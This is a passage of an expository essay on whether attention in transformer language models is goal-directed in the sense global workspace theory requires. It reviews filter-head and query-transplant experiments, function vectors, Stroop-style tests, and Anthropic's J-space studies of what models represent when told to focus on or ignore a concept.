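The "red apple" example shows how an instruction can change a query. The last position's query was (1.5, 0.5), which weights objects more than colours, and the head put 0.80 of its weight on "apple". For simplicity, suppose the query matrix leaves vectors unchanged, so the vector at the last position is also (1.5, 0.5). If the instruction "name the colour" comes after the text, and an early head attends to it and adds (−1, 1) to the vector at the last position, that vector becomes (0.5, 1.5). The later head uses the same query matrix, but its query now weights colours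 more than objects.

The score for "apple" becomes 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 0 = 1, and the score for "red" becomes 0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 2 = 3. The two scores have swapped, so the weights swap too.

| Added by the early head | Query | Score for "apple" | Score for "red" | Weight on "apple" | Weight on "red" | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | (8, 2) |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (5, 5) |
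| (−1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | (2, 8) |

The keys and the matrices are the same in every row. In the middle row, a weaker copy shifts the weights only part of the way, so the instruction's influence can vary in strength. As before, the example leaves out the other tokens in the context. In a real model, the words of the instruction would also have keys and would compete with "red" and "apple" for weight.

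This only works if training has shaped the two heads so that the early one writes the instruction's content in a form that the later one's query matrix picks up. Otherwise the instruction may barely affect the later head's attention weights. The architecture therefore allows instructions to steer attention but doesn't guarantee it. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, only key composition was significant, and most heads didn't build on one another at all. To find out whether large models use query composition to follow instructions, researchers have to intervene on them.

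### Moving a condition from one prompt to another

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that transplant a query. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", followed by a request to find the fruit. At the last position before the answer, some middle-layer heads consistently put their attention weight on the item that met the condition. The researchers named them filter heads, after the programming operation that selects the list items passing a test.

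To check that the query was responsible, they ran the model on a prompt with a request for a fruit and saved the query that one of these heads computed at the last position. Then they ran it on a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle, and replaced the head's query with the saved one. The head's attention weight moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list, although the request was still for a vehicle.

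Replacing one head's query often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, because the other filter heads were still looking for a vehicle. The researchers therefore searched for a small set of heads that would change the answer together, and arrived at 79, less than 2% of the model's heads. With all 79 queries replaced, the model rated the fruit the likeliest answer on the list in 86% of tests. They ran the same test in several other ways:

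| Test | Share in which the model chose the item meeting the transplanted condition |
|---|---|
| Type of object, such as fruit | 86% |
| Profession, such as actor | 84% |
| Landmarks in a given country | 58% |
| Nationality | 50% |
| Words that rhyme with a given word | 4% |
| Type of object, when the first list had no item that met the condition | 80% |
| Either of two types of object, using the sum of the two queries | 65% |
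| Type of object, but using 79 randomly chosen heads | 0% |

The researchers had identified the 79 heads using only types of object, so the 84% for professions suggests that the heads work with conditions in general. But the failure on rhymes suggests that they select by meaning, not sound. The test with no valid item in the first list rules out the possibility that the query simply carried the answer to the first question.

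After transplanting the queries, Sen Sharma and colleagues also swapped the keys of the fruit and another item in the second list, so that the "fruit" key sat at the position of, say, a pen. The model chose the other item in 78% of 552 tests. As in the smaller apple example, the query carries what to look for and the keys carry what each item is.

The model also needs these heads to find an item in a list. Blocking them at the last position, so that the heads could attend only to the marker at the start of the text, cut accuracy to 22.5% on requests that the model had previously answered correctly every time. Blocking randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 99.6%. For two other tasks, blocking the corresponding heads had less effect. Accuracy stayed at about 90% for counting the vehicles in a list and near 99% for saying whether the list contained a certain kind of item, so the model must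 have other ways of doing these two tasks.

The saved query contained a condition that the text stated only earlier, in the question. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so heads in earlier layers must have brought the condition to the last position before the filter heads computed their queries. This amounts to query composition in a model with 70 billion parameters. The result passes a strict version of the psychologists' test, because the selection followed the transplanted request while the text stayed the same, but that alone doesn't settle whether the selection counts as state-dependent attention.

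Variengien and Winsor (2023) showed something similar earlier in *Look Before You Leap*, but less precisely, because they replaced the whole vector at the last position in a middle layer, not just the queries of a few heads. When they took the vector from a prompt that asked for the city in a story and put it into a prompt with a different story, about Bob in Paris, the model answered "Paris". They tried 18 open models on tasks that included translation and reading code. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, the probability of the answer to the transplanted request was at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives to a correct answer. They concluded that the middle layers work out the request at the last position and the later layers fetch the answer from the text.

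### Does the instruction come before the text or after it?

In the main filter-head experiments, the question came after the list. Because of the mask, a question placed there can change what later positions read from the list items' vectors, but not the vectors themselves.

If the instruction comes first, every item on the list can attend to it. The instruction can then change the items' vectors, and with them their keys and values. In the "red apple" example, "name the colour" might cause an early head to raise the colour number of "red" from 1 to 2. The key for "red" would become (0, 4), and even with the original query of (1.5, 0.5), the weight on "red" would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. The instruction can also change the last position's query, so an instruction at the beginning can affect the selection in two ways.

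Llama-70B answered 99.3% of the object questions correctly in either order, but it seems to have used a different method for each. When the question came first, transplanting the filter heads' queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that in that case the model checks each item against the condition as it processes the list and stores the result as a flag in the item's vector, so the last position only has to find the flagged item.

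They tested this by replacing each item's vectors with vectors for the same word from an unrelated text, which would carry no flag. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. They also moved the flag by giving one item vectors from a prompt in which it was the right answer, and the other items vectors from prompts in which they were wrong answers. When the question came first, the model tended to choose the flagged item, even though the question asked for something else.

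The flag resembles attention in the brain more closely than an attention weight does, because it is stored in the item's own vector and is available to any later position.

Once the model has stored a flag, later text cannot remove it. Suppose the user asks for a fruit, gives a list, and then asks for a vehicle from the same list. The items' vectors will still record which one is a fruit. To answer the second question, the model has to select with new queries or write the list out again after the new question, so that the items get new vectors. By contrast, the vision network that Salehi and colleagues built could process the same picture again with a new goal.

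### Attention gathers more when the task needs it

Transplants show that a request can redirect attention. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, measured how much the request matters when the text is identical. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, read passages in various languages. In one version, a table in the prompt gave a symbol for each language, and the model had to produce the symbol for the passage's language. The control kept the passage, table and answer format but asked a question that didn't depend on the language. The model got 94% right in both versions, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the results.

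Mazaheri then replaced the output of a single attention layer at the last position with that layer's output for a passage in a different language. If the layer was bringing in information about the language, the other language's name should now rank higher among the words the model was ready to produce a few layers later. For layer 39 of 64, the swap improved the name's rank by a factor of about 40 when the task needed the language and about 1.25 when it didn't. On Mazaheri's logarithmic scale, the first effect is 16.5 times the second.

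Some information about the language reached the last position whatever the question was. In the control version, a simple decoder trained on the vectors there identified the language 58% of the time, compared with about 9% for a decoder trained on scrambled labels. When the question asked for the language directly, accuracy rose to 81%. Mazaheri concludes that attention gathers more of this information when the task requires it, and that the task doesn't simply allow or block the use of information already at that position. The increase is a matter of degree, like the rise in the weight on "red" in the table.

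This is good evidence that the task changes what attention delivers, but weaker evidence about how, because Mazaheri could not trace the information back to particular words in the passage. The attention weights, the vectors the heads copied, or both may have changed. The results also depend on the measure. Mazaheri found that the concentration around layer 39 nearly disappears when measured by percentile rank, which compresses differences among the words near the top.

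### Heads that carry the task

If filter heads read a condition from the vector at the last position, some earlier heads must have written it there. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) showed models examples of a task, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago" for naming a country's capital, and found a small number of heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. When they added these outputs together and inserted the sum, which they called a function vector, into a prompt with no examples, the model performed the task.

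Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method from examples to instructions like "Map a country to its capital city", mainly in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. To find the heads that carried the instruction, they replaced it with text that gave no information about the task, such as an instruction for another task. They restored one head's normal output at a time and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They then summed the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effect and added the result to the model's residual stream a third of the way through its layers. On prompts that contained only the item, such as "Egypt", accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

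Most of these heads differed from the ones that carry examples. The two top-20 lists shared only seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion ones. Instruction vectors also worked much better in models trained to follow instructions than in models trained only to predict text. This makes sense if training has to build the connection between an instruction and later processing.

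Function vectors are weaker evidence about selection than filter heads. A vector that makes a model answer "Cairo" to "Egypt" might work through the feed-forward networks, which can supply facts without changing where attention heads put their weight. When Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the queries of 79 function-vector heads in their list test, the model chose the transplanted condition's item in only 0.2% of cases. These heads may still contribute by writing the task into the vector from which filter heads compute their queries. That would link the instruction to what filter heads select, but showing it would take an experiment on both kinds of head together.

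The task representation also seems to be active only intermittently. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that representations that can transfer a task to another prompt tend to be active only at certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. The paper's attempts to transfer tasks with function vectors failed in Gemma 3 models. The instruction stays in the context, and attention can retrieve it wherever the model has to answer, but such a model doesn't hold the task representation in one place while it processes the text.

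A head that helps represent a task doesn't always help with the answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes heads that lower the probability of the correct answer on some tasks and raise it on others. One head in layer 11 attended heavily to tokens that only mark the format of the examples. But shuffling the values it copied, while keeping its attention weights fixed, reduced its effect against the correct answer, so that effect came mostly from the content of the examples. A head's attention weights can therefore be a poor guide to what it contributes.

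### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) looks for the attention heads that let a model use a fact from any point in a long text. The standard test hides a sentence, the needle, among irrelevant passages and asks a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes each token of its answer, a head scores a point if its largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. According to *DySCO* (2026), which uses such heads to improve long-context answers, they typically make up less than 5% of a model's heads.

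*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this score counts only word-for-word copying, so a head that finds the relevant passage for the model to paraphrase might score zero. The paper instead measures how much weight heads give to the relevant text when they process the question, which is closer to goal-directed selection.

The copying score is weak evidence that the question guides the head. Once the model has written the needle's first few words, an induction head could copy the rest without using the question. A needle about a picnic in the middle of essays about software might also attract attention because it is out of place, as the flashing light attracts the traveller at the airport. A better test would be to hide several needles in one document and change only the question. If the same heads moved their weight from one needle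 to another, the question would be guiding them.

### Capture by irrelevant text

Attention that follows a goal should also resist distraction. Variengien and Winsor added sequences to their prompts that led models to produce a word unrelated to the question, and Pythia-12b then answered only 15.5% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when they took the vector that carried the question in a single prompt without a distracting sequence and inserted it into the disrupted prompts. Evidently the model could still find the answers in the text, but the distracting sequences had interfered with how it represented the question.

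An instruction to avoid a concept can make some attention heads attend to it more. People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Average attention to the words for a concept was slightly lower when the model was told to avoid the concept than when the prompt only mentioned it. But some heads in the middle layers gave those words more weight. The largest increase, in layer 14, was 0.068 of a head's total weight.

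This may not be a failure. To describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, a model has to keep track of what it is avoiding, and a few heads that attend to the forbidden word could help. The control was also inconclusive, because average attention to the original concept's words was about the same when Ramnauth and Scassellati told the model to avoid some other concept. The experiment shows that instructions of this kind affect particular heads, but not whether a model can drop a concept on request. Anthropic's experiments on holding a concept in mind test that more directly.

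Patel, Wang and Fan gave models a version of the Stroop test, a well-known psychology test of distraction, in which they had to name the ink color of each word in pictures of word lists. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o was right for 91% of the words on lists of five, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy stayed stable up to 20 words but was 24% at 40. When lists mixed words that matched their ink color with words that didn't, accuracy on the mismatched words fell almost to zero. Results were similar for three models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

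People stay accurate on long lists, so this is a real difference, but it may not be entirely a failure of control. Neuroscience News reports that the models read the words almost perfectly and did very well on lists in which word and ink matched. But a model can get a matching list right by reading the words, so neither result shows that it could identify 40 ink colours in order. A model that couldn't would do badly on mismatched lists however well it controlled its attention.

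Some models make no mistakes on short lists. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 open models pictures of two colour words and asked for the ink colour of each. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 VL got every answer right. When the second word's ink differed from the colour it named, all but the largest model gave the correct answer a higher probability if the first word had also been mismatched. People show the same pattern, which psychologists explain as one conflict leading a person to exert more control over the next. Hu warns that the first conflict might instead make the instructions clearer to the model.

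Hu also found part of the mechanism in a smaller model, InternVL 3.5 4B. A group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active on the second of two mismatched words. Setting these features to zero raised errors on a mismatched second word from 17.5% to 59.2% after a matching first word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after a mismatched one. It had little effect on second words that matched their ink. This is causal evidence that these features help the model follow the instruction when the picture suggests another answer.

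A plain-text version of the test avoids the problem of seeing colours. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models a colour word with a colour label and asked for the label. Accuracy fell from 93% when the two matched to 56% when they didn't. For people doing the usual task with ink, it fell from 98% to 93%. On mismatched trials, the models answered with the irrelevant word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. These averages are a poor guide to the best current systems, because the models ranged from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters and all but three had to answer without reasoning first.

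Another classic test, the flanker task, asks people to respond to the middle item in a row and ignore its neighbours. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used rows of letters. In "XXCXX", X and C require the same response, but in "BBCBB", B and C require different responses. The models were almost perfect on the first kind of row but right only about 40–60% of the time on the second, well below people. In Hou and colleagues' version with arrows, conflicting neighbours raised the models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for people, but the models varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

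Errors on these tests could arise because attention goes to the wrong item, or because the model uses the right item badly. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, separated the two with the n-back task, in which the model sees a series of letters and has to say whether the current one matches the letter a set number of places back. In all three model families tested, the heads responsible for the task attended to the correct earlier letter even on most of the matches that the model missed. Sharpening their attention made almost no difference to performance, but suppressing information about the identity of the other letters improved it in nearly every condition and helped more in larger models. On most of the missed matches, the instruction had directed attention to the correct letter, but the competing letters still affected the answer.

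## Can a model control what it represents when told to?

An instruction can change which words an attention head weights most. Testing whether it can also control what enters a workspace requires a candidate workspace and a way to read it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe both in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

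### Reading the J-space

People can usually put a conscious thought into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activity that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model would become more likely to produce, now or later in the text, if the vector at one position and layer changed slightly.

A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final layer's vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged this table over a thousand short texts, over every position t in them, and over t and all the positions t′ that follow it:

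J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h is the vector in the residual stream. The model has a matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying that matrix by J(ℓ) gives one direction per token, called the token's J-lens vector. Moving the residual stream along the vector for "orange" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "orange" at some point. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. The J-lens scores the vector at a position against all the J-lens vectors and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

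There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activity that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce in combination. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activity, and it has meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

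The researchers tested whether the model uses this content by changing it. Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" was at the top of the list just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer vector's contribution with an equal amount of the rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby". This result partly follows from the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on output. It is less obvious that the model would also reason with these directions. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model had "spider" in its J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku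 4.5.

### Copying one thing while thinking about another

In the main experiment on control, the model copied a sentence while following an instruction about what to think about. For example, Sonnet 4.5 had to write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-space partway through "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" near it. At other layers, the top words described the mental task, such as "thinking" and "imagery". In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next piece of "crookedly".

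When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying, "nine" appeared at that point, followed by "seven" in later layers. In a third task, the model was told to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout included "forty" and near misses such as 39 and 41.

The researchers repeated all three tasks many times, telling the model to think about the target, telling it to ignore the target, or giving no instruction. In the fruit and arithmetic tasks, a trial counted as positive if the target was the top word at any layer on any token of the copied sentence. The rate of positive trials was about zero with no instruction. It was substantial when the model was told to think about the target, and tended to rise with model size. When the model was told to ignore the target, the rate was much lower but still above zero.

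### How much of this is priming?

These three conditions can't show control by themselves. A prompt that tells the model to think about citrus fruits also contains the words "citrus fruits", and reading a word can bring related ideas to mind without any intention to think about them, which psychologists call priming. Gurnee and colleagues therefore added a condition that names the target without any instruction, and another that forbids thinking about it. They used five to eight wordings of each condition. The table shows the pattern in the fruit and arithmetic tasks.

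| Condition | Example | How often the target reached the top of the J-space readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The prompt doesn't name the target | Almost never |
| Mention | The prompt names the target and says nothing more about it | On most trials |
| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" | Only modestly more often than after a mention |
| Don't think | "whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as after a mention |
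| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a mention, but above zero |

Most of the rise from zero therefore comes from naming the concept, and the instruction to focus adds little. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares concepts Claude had to avoid, concepts it had to think about, and concepts the prompt never mentioned. It leaves out the comparison with a bare mention, so a reader could easily mistake an effect that is mostly priming for control.

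However, the measure may understate the effect of the instruction to focus. A ten-token sentence read at 25 layers gives the target concept 250 chances to rank first, and one success is enough. The measure would therefore hardly distinguish a mention that activates the concept briefly from an instruction that keeps it active throughout the sentence. Counting the tokens for which the concept ranks first would be a better test.

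The clearest sign of control is the difference between the "mention" and "ignore" prompts. Both name the concept, so priming by the word alone should affect them equally. In every model, the concept appeared in the J-space much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant, so its presence there depends partly on what the prompt says about it. This control is limited, since telling the model not to think about the concept had almost no effect. People also struggle when told not to think of a white bear, so this failure is weak evidence that models lack the kind of control people have.

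Priming could count towards the first half of state-dependent attention (GWT-4), because earlier content influences what enters next. But if a concept enters whenever the text names it, the text determines the selection, as the flashing light does for the traveller. To keep a sequence of thoughts on a task, a system must also be able to leave out what it has just read.

The counting task did not follow the pattern in the table. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that counting is harder to do and to specify. In Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true count ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on how they worded the instruction.

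### The same passage after two questions

A second design avoids naming the concept. The model receives one of two questions, followed by the same short passage. One question asks it to predict the next word, which requires using some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asks it to name that property. Because the question comes first, it can affect how the model processes the passage.

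One passage led up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the J-space while it read. When it was asked what part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared there at three positions in the passage. The same pattern held for tense and four other properties, including dialect and tone. The model's next-word predictions fit the property each time. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". So the model used the information under both questions, and the question affected whether the name of the property entered the J-space.

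This is better evidence of selection than the copying task because the question doesn't contain the answer. But it does contain "part of speech", which might prime "adjective" along with "noun" and "verb". A stricter control would use those words in both prompts but require the answer in only one. Mazaheri's experiment on Qwen3.6-27B came closer by changing only the question, and the task still affected what attention gathered.

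Six examples are also a small sample, but Gurnee and colleagues ran a related test on eleven passages. Language models keep track of how long a line of text is so that they can break the next one in the right place. The researchers gave the model the same passage with three different tasks and looked for numbers in the J-space. They then replaced any number from 40 to 49 there with the corresponding number in the sixties. The results for one passage were typical:

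| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage, with line breaks | None | Breaks the line at about the right width | Breaks it at the same place |
| Say how many characters the line has | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

All three tasks depend on the count, but it entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or do something further with it. Priming doesn't easily explain the last row, because the number 46 is not in the prompt and the model never has to write it. Yet numbers appeared at more positions than when it had to write the number. The swap also shows that the model used what had entered the J-space.

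Some properties of a text, however, seem to enter the J-space whether or not the task calls for them. In a test with eight passages in various languages, the name of the language appeared there about equally often in all the tasks. One task was simply to continue the passage, and swapping one language's name for another had no effect on it.

### What an instruction leaves unchanged

An instruction might change the model's whole representation of a text, not only the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They ran the same test for tense, part of speech and capitalisation, using 24 texts for each of the four properties.

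The first measure was how strongly words such as "python" registered in the J-space. The second used the direction that separates real Python code from other code in the model's activity, with the part in the J-space removed. The instruction typically raised the first measure by several standard deviations but left the second within about one standard deviation of its normal level. Real examples of the property, such as Python code, moved the second measure by three to six standard deviations. The second measure could also rise without the first. A real past-tense sentence raised it by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-space ranking.

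The instruction therefore did not make the model process JavaScript as if it were Python. We would expect this of imagination, since a person who imagines that a page is in another language still sees the same letters. The test is weaker evidence about control. The instruction names Python, and merely mentioning Python might also have raised the J-space measure. The test also tracks only one direction for each property, so it could have missed other changes in the text's vectors. Instructions seemed to change these vectors in Llama-70B, which flagged the matching list item when the question came first.

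### Holding a concept in order to avoid it

If an unwanted concept stays in the J-space, the model may have failed to suppress it, or it may have to represent the concept to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues examined the second possibility with sentences that imply something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. The model had to name the country described, or name a different one.

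They then removed the J-lens vector for the implied answer, such as "France", from the early J-space layers. The model could still name France when asked. But when it had to give a different country, its probability of saying "France" by mistake rose about fivefold across 63 items. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind had a smaller effect. The model evidently uses the early representation of France to keep itself from saying it, which resembles the top-down control that people need on the Stroop task.

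This explains only some unwanted concepts. A model has to keep track of France to avoid saying it, but it doesn't have to keep track of citrus fruits to copy a sentence about a painting. If it is told not to think about citrus fruits while copying, the instruction itself is the only reason to represent them.

The model may detect when it fails to suppress a concept. In a further copying experiment with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-space. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there on 93% of these trials, and "damn" on 82%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as self-monitoring. But there were hardly any trials with successful suppression to compare with, so the words may reflect the instruction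 rather than the failure. Even if the model detects the failure, it doesn't seem to correct it.

### Competition for limited space

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that 25 active J-lens vectors is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. They suspect that the number is inflated because several words can stand for one idea. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any time across all layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were in the J-space after it had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category, which brought the individual words into the J-space.

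When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words. This shows that new material competes with old, but it doesn't show control, because the model wasn't told to hold on to the animals. Testing control would mean telling the model to keep the animals in mind while the colours arrived.

Another experiment did give the model two goals at once. While copying a sentence, it had to think about two concepts, or think about one concept and solve an arithmetic problem. The model represented two concepts on the same token about as often as chance would predict, but it rarely did so with a concept and an arithmetic answer. Where one was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. The model seemed to divide the sentence between them. Adding the concept moderately reduced how often the answer was represented anywhere in the sentence,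 from 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only task to 72%.

Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, so they proposed presenting a stimulus at graded strengths and checking whether the J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond gradually. Gurnee and colleagues added a similar experiment, in which they replaced the starting vector of a country's name with mixtures of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. In early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activity for one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. With the most ambiguous mixtures, it was close to one country in some sentences and to the other in the rest.

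This resembles ignition but differs in important ways. The brain can respond either way to the same stimulus, whereas here the sentence around the mixture changed from trial to trial. Activity outside the J-space also became all-or-none, though slightly later. The experiment varied only the stimulus, so it doesn't show that a goal can change the outcome of the competition. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", and that it is unclear whether the J-space's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

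### Heads that carry J-space content

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that specialise in carrying J-space content to later positions. They scored each head on how strongly it passes on J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and on whether each vector's output resembles that vector more than the other J-lens vectors. They called the top-scoring 1% of heads in the J-space's range of layers "broadcast heads".

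To test what these broadcast heads do, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-space stayed there, compared with 86% when they silenced the same number of random heads in the same layers. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The effect on what the model could report was much larger. In one test, the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector while the model read a message, then asked it what thought had been planted. It named the concept 54% of the time normally and 9% without the broadcast heads.

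J-space content matters for selection if it also influences where heads attend, which query composition would allow. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors with the matrices of heads in neighbouring layers. The vectors matched the value and output matrices, which determine what a head copies, much more strongly than ordinary directions did. They matched the query and key matrices less strongly, though still more than random directions would. J-space content is therefore mainly something that attention moves, and there is weaker evidence that it steers attention.

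That comparison uses only the model's weights, so it can't show what guides a head during a particular task. A few heads could still rely on the J-space for their queries. Researchers could test this by changing "fruit" to "vehicle" in the J-space and checking whether filter heads attend to a different item on the list.

### A set, a stream or a workspace?

In the *External commentary*, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims that the phrase "global workspace" can conflate. The weakest is that a model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. A stronger claim is that these representations form a privileged stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and the current contents influence what enters next. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as global workspace theory describes it, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting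 to all of them.

They consider the evidence for a privileged set strong. They also find signs of a stream in the capacity limits, in the broadcast heads and in the way one result leads to the next. For example, when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in that order. They do not find these signs conclusive, because the J-space can cover only single-token concepts, so it may miss much of a real workspace and make its capacity look smaller than it is. The broadcast heads' scores are also averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space.

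The experiments are not enough to support the third claim. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules. J-space content broadly influences later processing, but that does not show that it reaches every module.

Both groups acknowledge that what causes something to enter the J-space is still unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the same information can be in the J-space or outside it depending on the question, which suggests something like attentional selection. But if each kind of content enters by its own route, the instructions in the control experiments to think about fruit and to count characters might work through unrelated circuits, and no single process would be choosing between fruit and numbers. The different results in the counting task fit that possibility, although the difficulty of the task could also explain them.

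Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team studying the internal workings of language models, reports in the same collection that the core claims also hold in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights, so the J-space is unlikely to be unique to Claude. Nanda finds the evidence for a shared space of intermediate results overwhelming, but he is not convinced of every detail of its structure and takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

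In Claude, swapping the middle step of a two-step question worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model reaches the answer through that step. The evidence was less clear in Qwen, where the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda checked. That could happen if "France" and "Paris" shared a general direction for Frenchness, so that swapping one partly swapped the other. Nanda thinks this is unlikely to explain the Claude results.

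Nanda also suggests a reason models would keep such a space. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up many facts at once, such as basketball and Chicago, before later text determines which are relevant. A query at a later position then retrieves the relevant one, such as "basketball" if the sentence needs a sport. On this account, much of the content is there regardless of the task, and the selection happens at retrieval. This can't fully explain the character counts, since the same passage led to numbers in the J-space with some questions but not with another.

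## Does a single forward pass meet the requirement for state-dependent attention?

Butlin and colleagues considered this question for transformer-based language models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. They described an argument that transformers have all four properties from global workspace theory, including state-dependent attention (GWT-4), and explained why they found the argument weak.

### The argument from the residual stream

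The argument treats the parts of the network that process each position as the modules, and the residual stream as the workspace. The stream has fewer dimensions than the layers that write to it and read from it, so it could count as a bottleneck. Later attention heads can use the stream's contents to influence processing at other positions, which could count as broadcast. Each layer computes its output from the stream, so what it adds depends on what earlier layers have written there. The system's state therefore helps determine what enters the supposed workspace, which is the reason for thinking that a forward pass meets GWT-4.

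Butlin and colleagues doubt that the residual stream is a bottleneck, since it is as wide as the input to the whole network. Their main objection is that transformers are not recurrent. In a global workspace, a module sends a result to the workspace and can later receive the workspace's contents. In a transformer, when a head in layer 10 writes to the stream, only later layers can read the result, because layer 10 has already run.

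Defining modules more broadly would avoid this objection but make them hard to distinguish from the workspace. Suppose we treat all the components that recall facts, spread over layers 10 to 40, as one memory module. This module can receive information back, because its components in layer 40 can read what other modules wrote in layer 20. But its own components also communicate through the stream, so the stream belongs to both the module and the workspace. Butlin and colleagues conclude that a transformer either has modules confined to particular layers, and so no global broadcast, or has modules that we can't distinguish from the workspace. They see "only a relatively weak case" that large language models have any of the four properties.

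The J-space has since weakened part of this objection. In 2023, the candidate workspace was the whole residual stream. The J-space is a small part of the stream, and researchers can change its contents without changing the rest. A memory module spread over many layers could therefore use the rest of the stream to communicate internally and the J-space to exchange results with other modules. Nobody has shown that a model is organised this way, but a transformer could in principle have a workspace distinct from its modules.

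### Can layers do the work of recurrence?

A feedforward network with enough layers can reproduce any finite run of a network with feedback loops, provided that the layers share weights. For example, suppose a recurrent network adds one to its input and feeds each output back in as the next input. Starting from 4, it reaches 7 after three rounds. Three identical "add one" layers stacked in sequence give the same answer without a loop.

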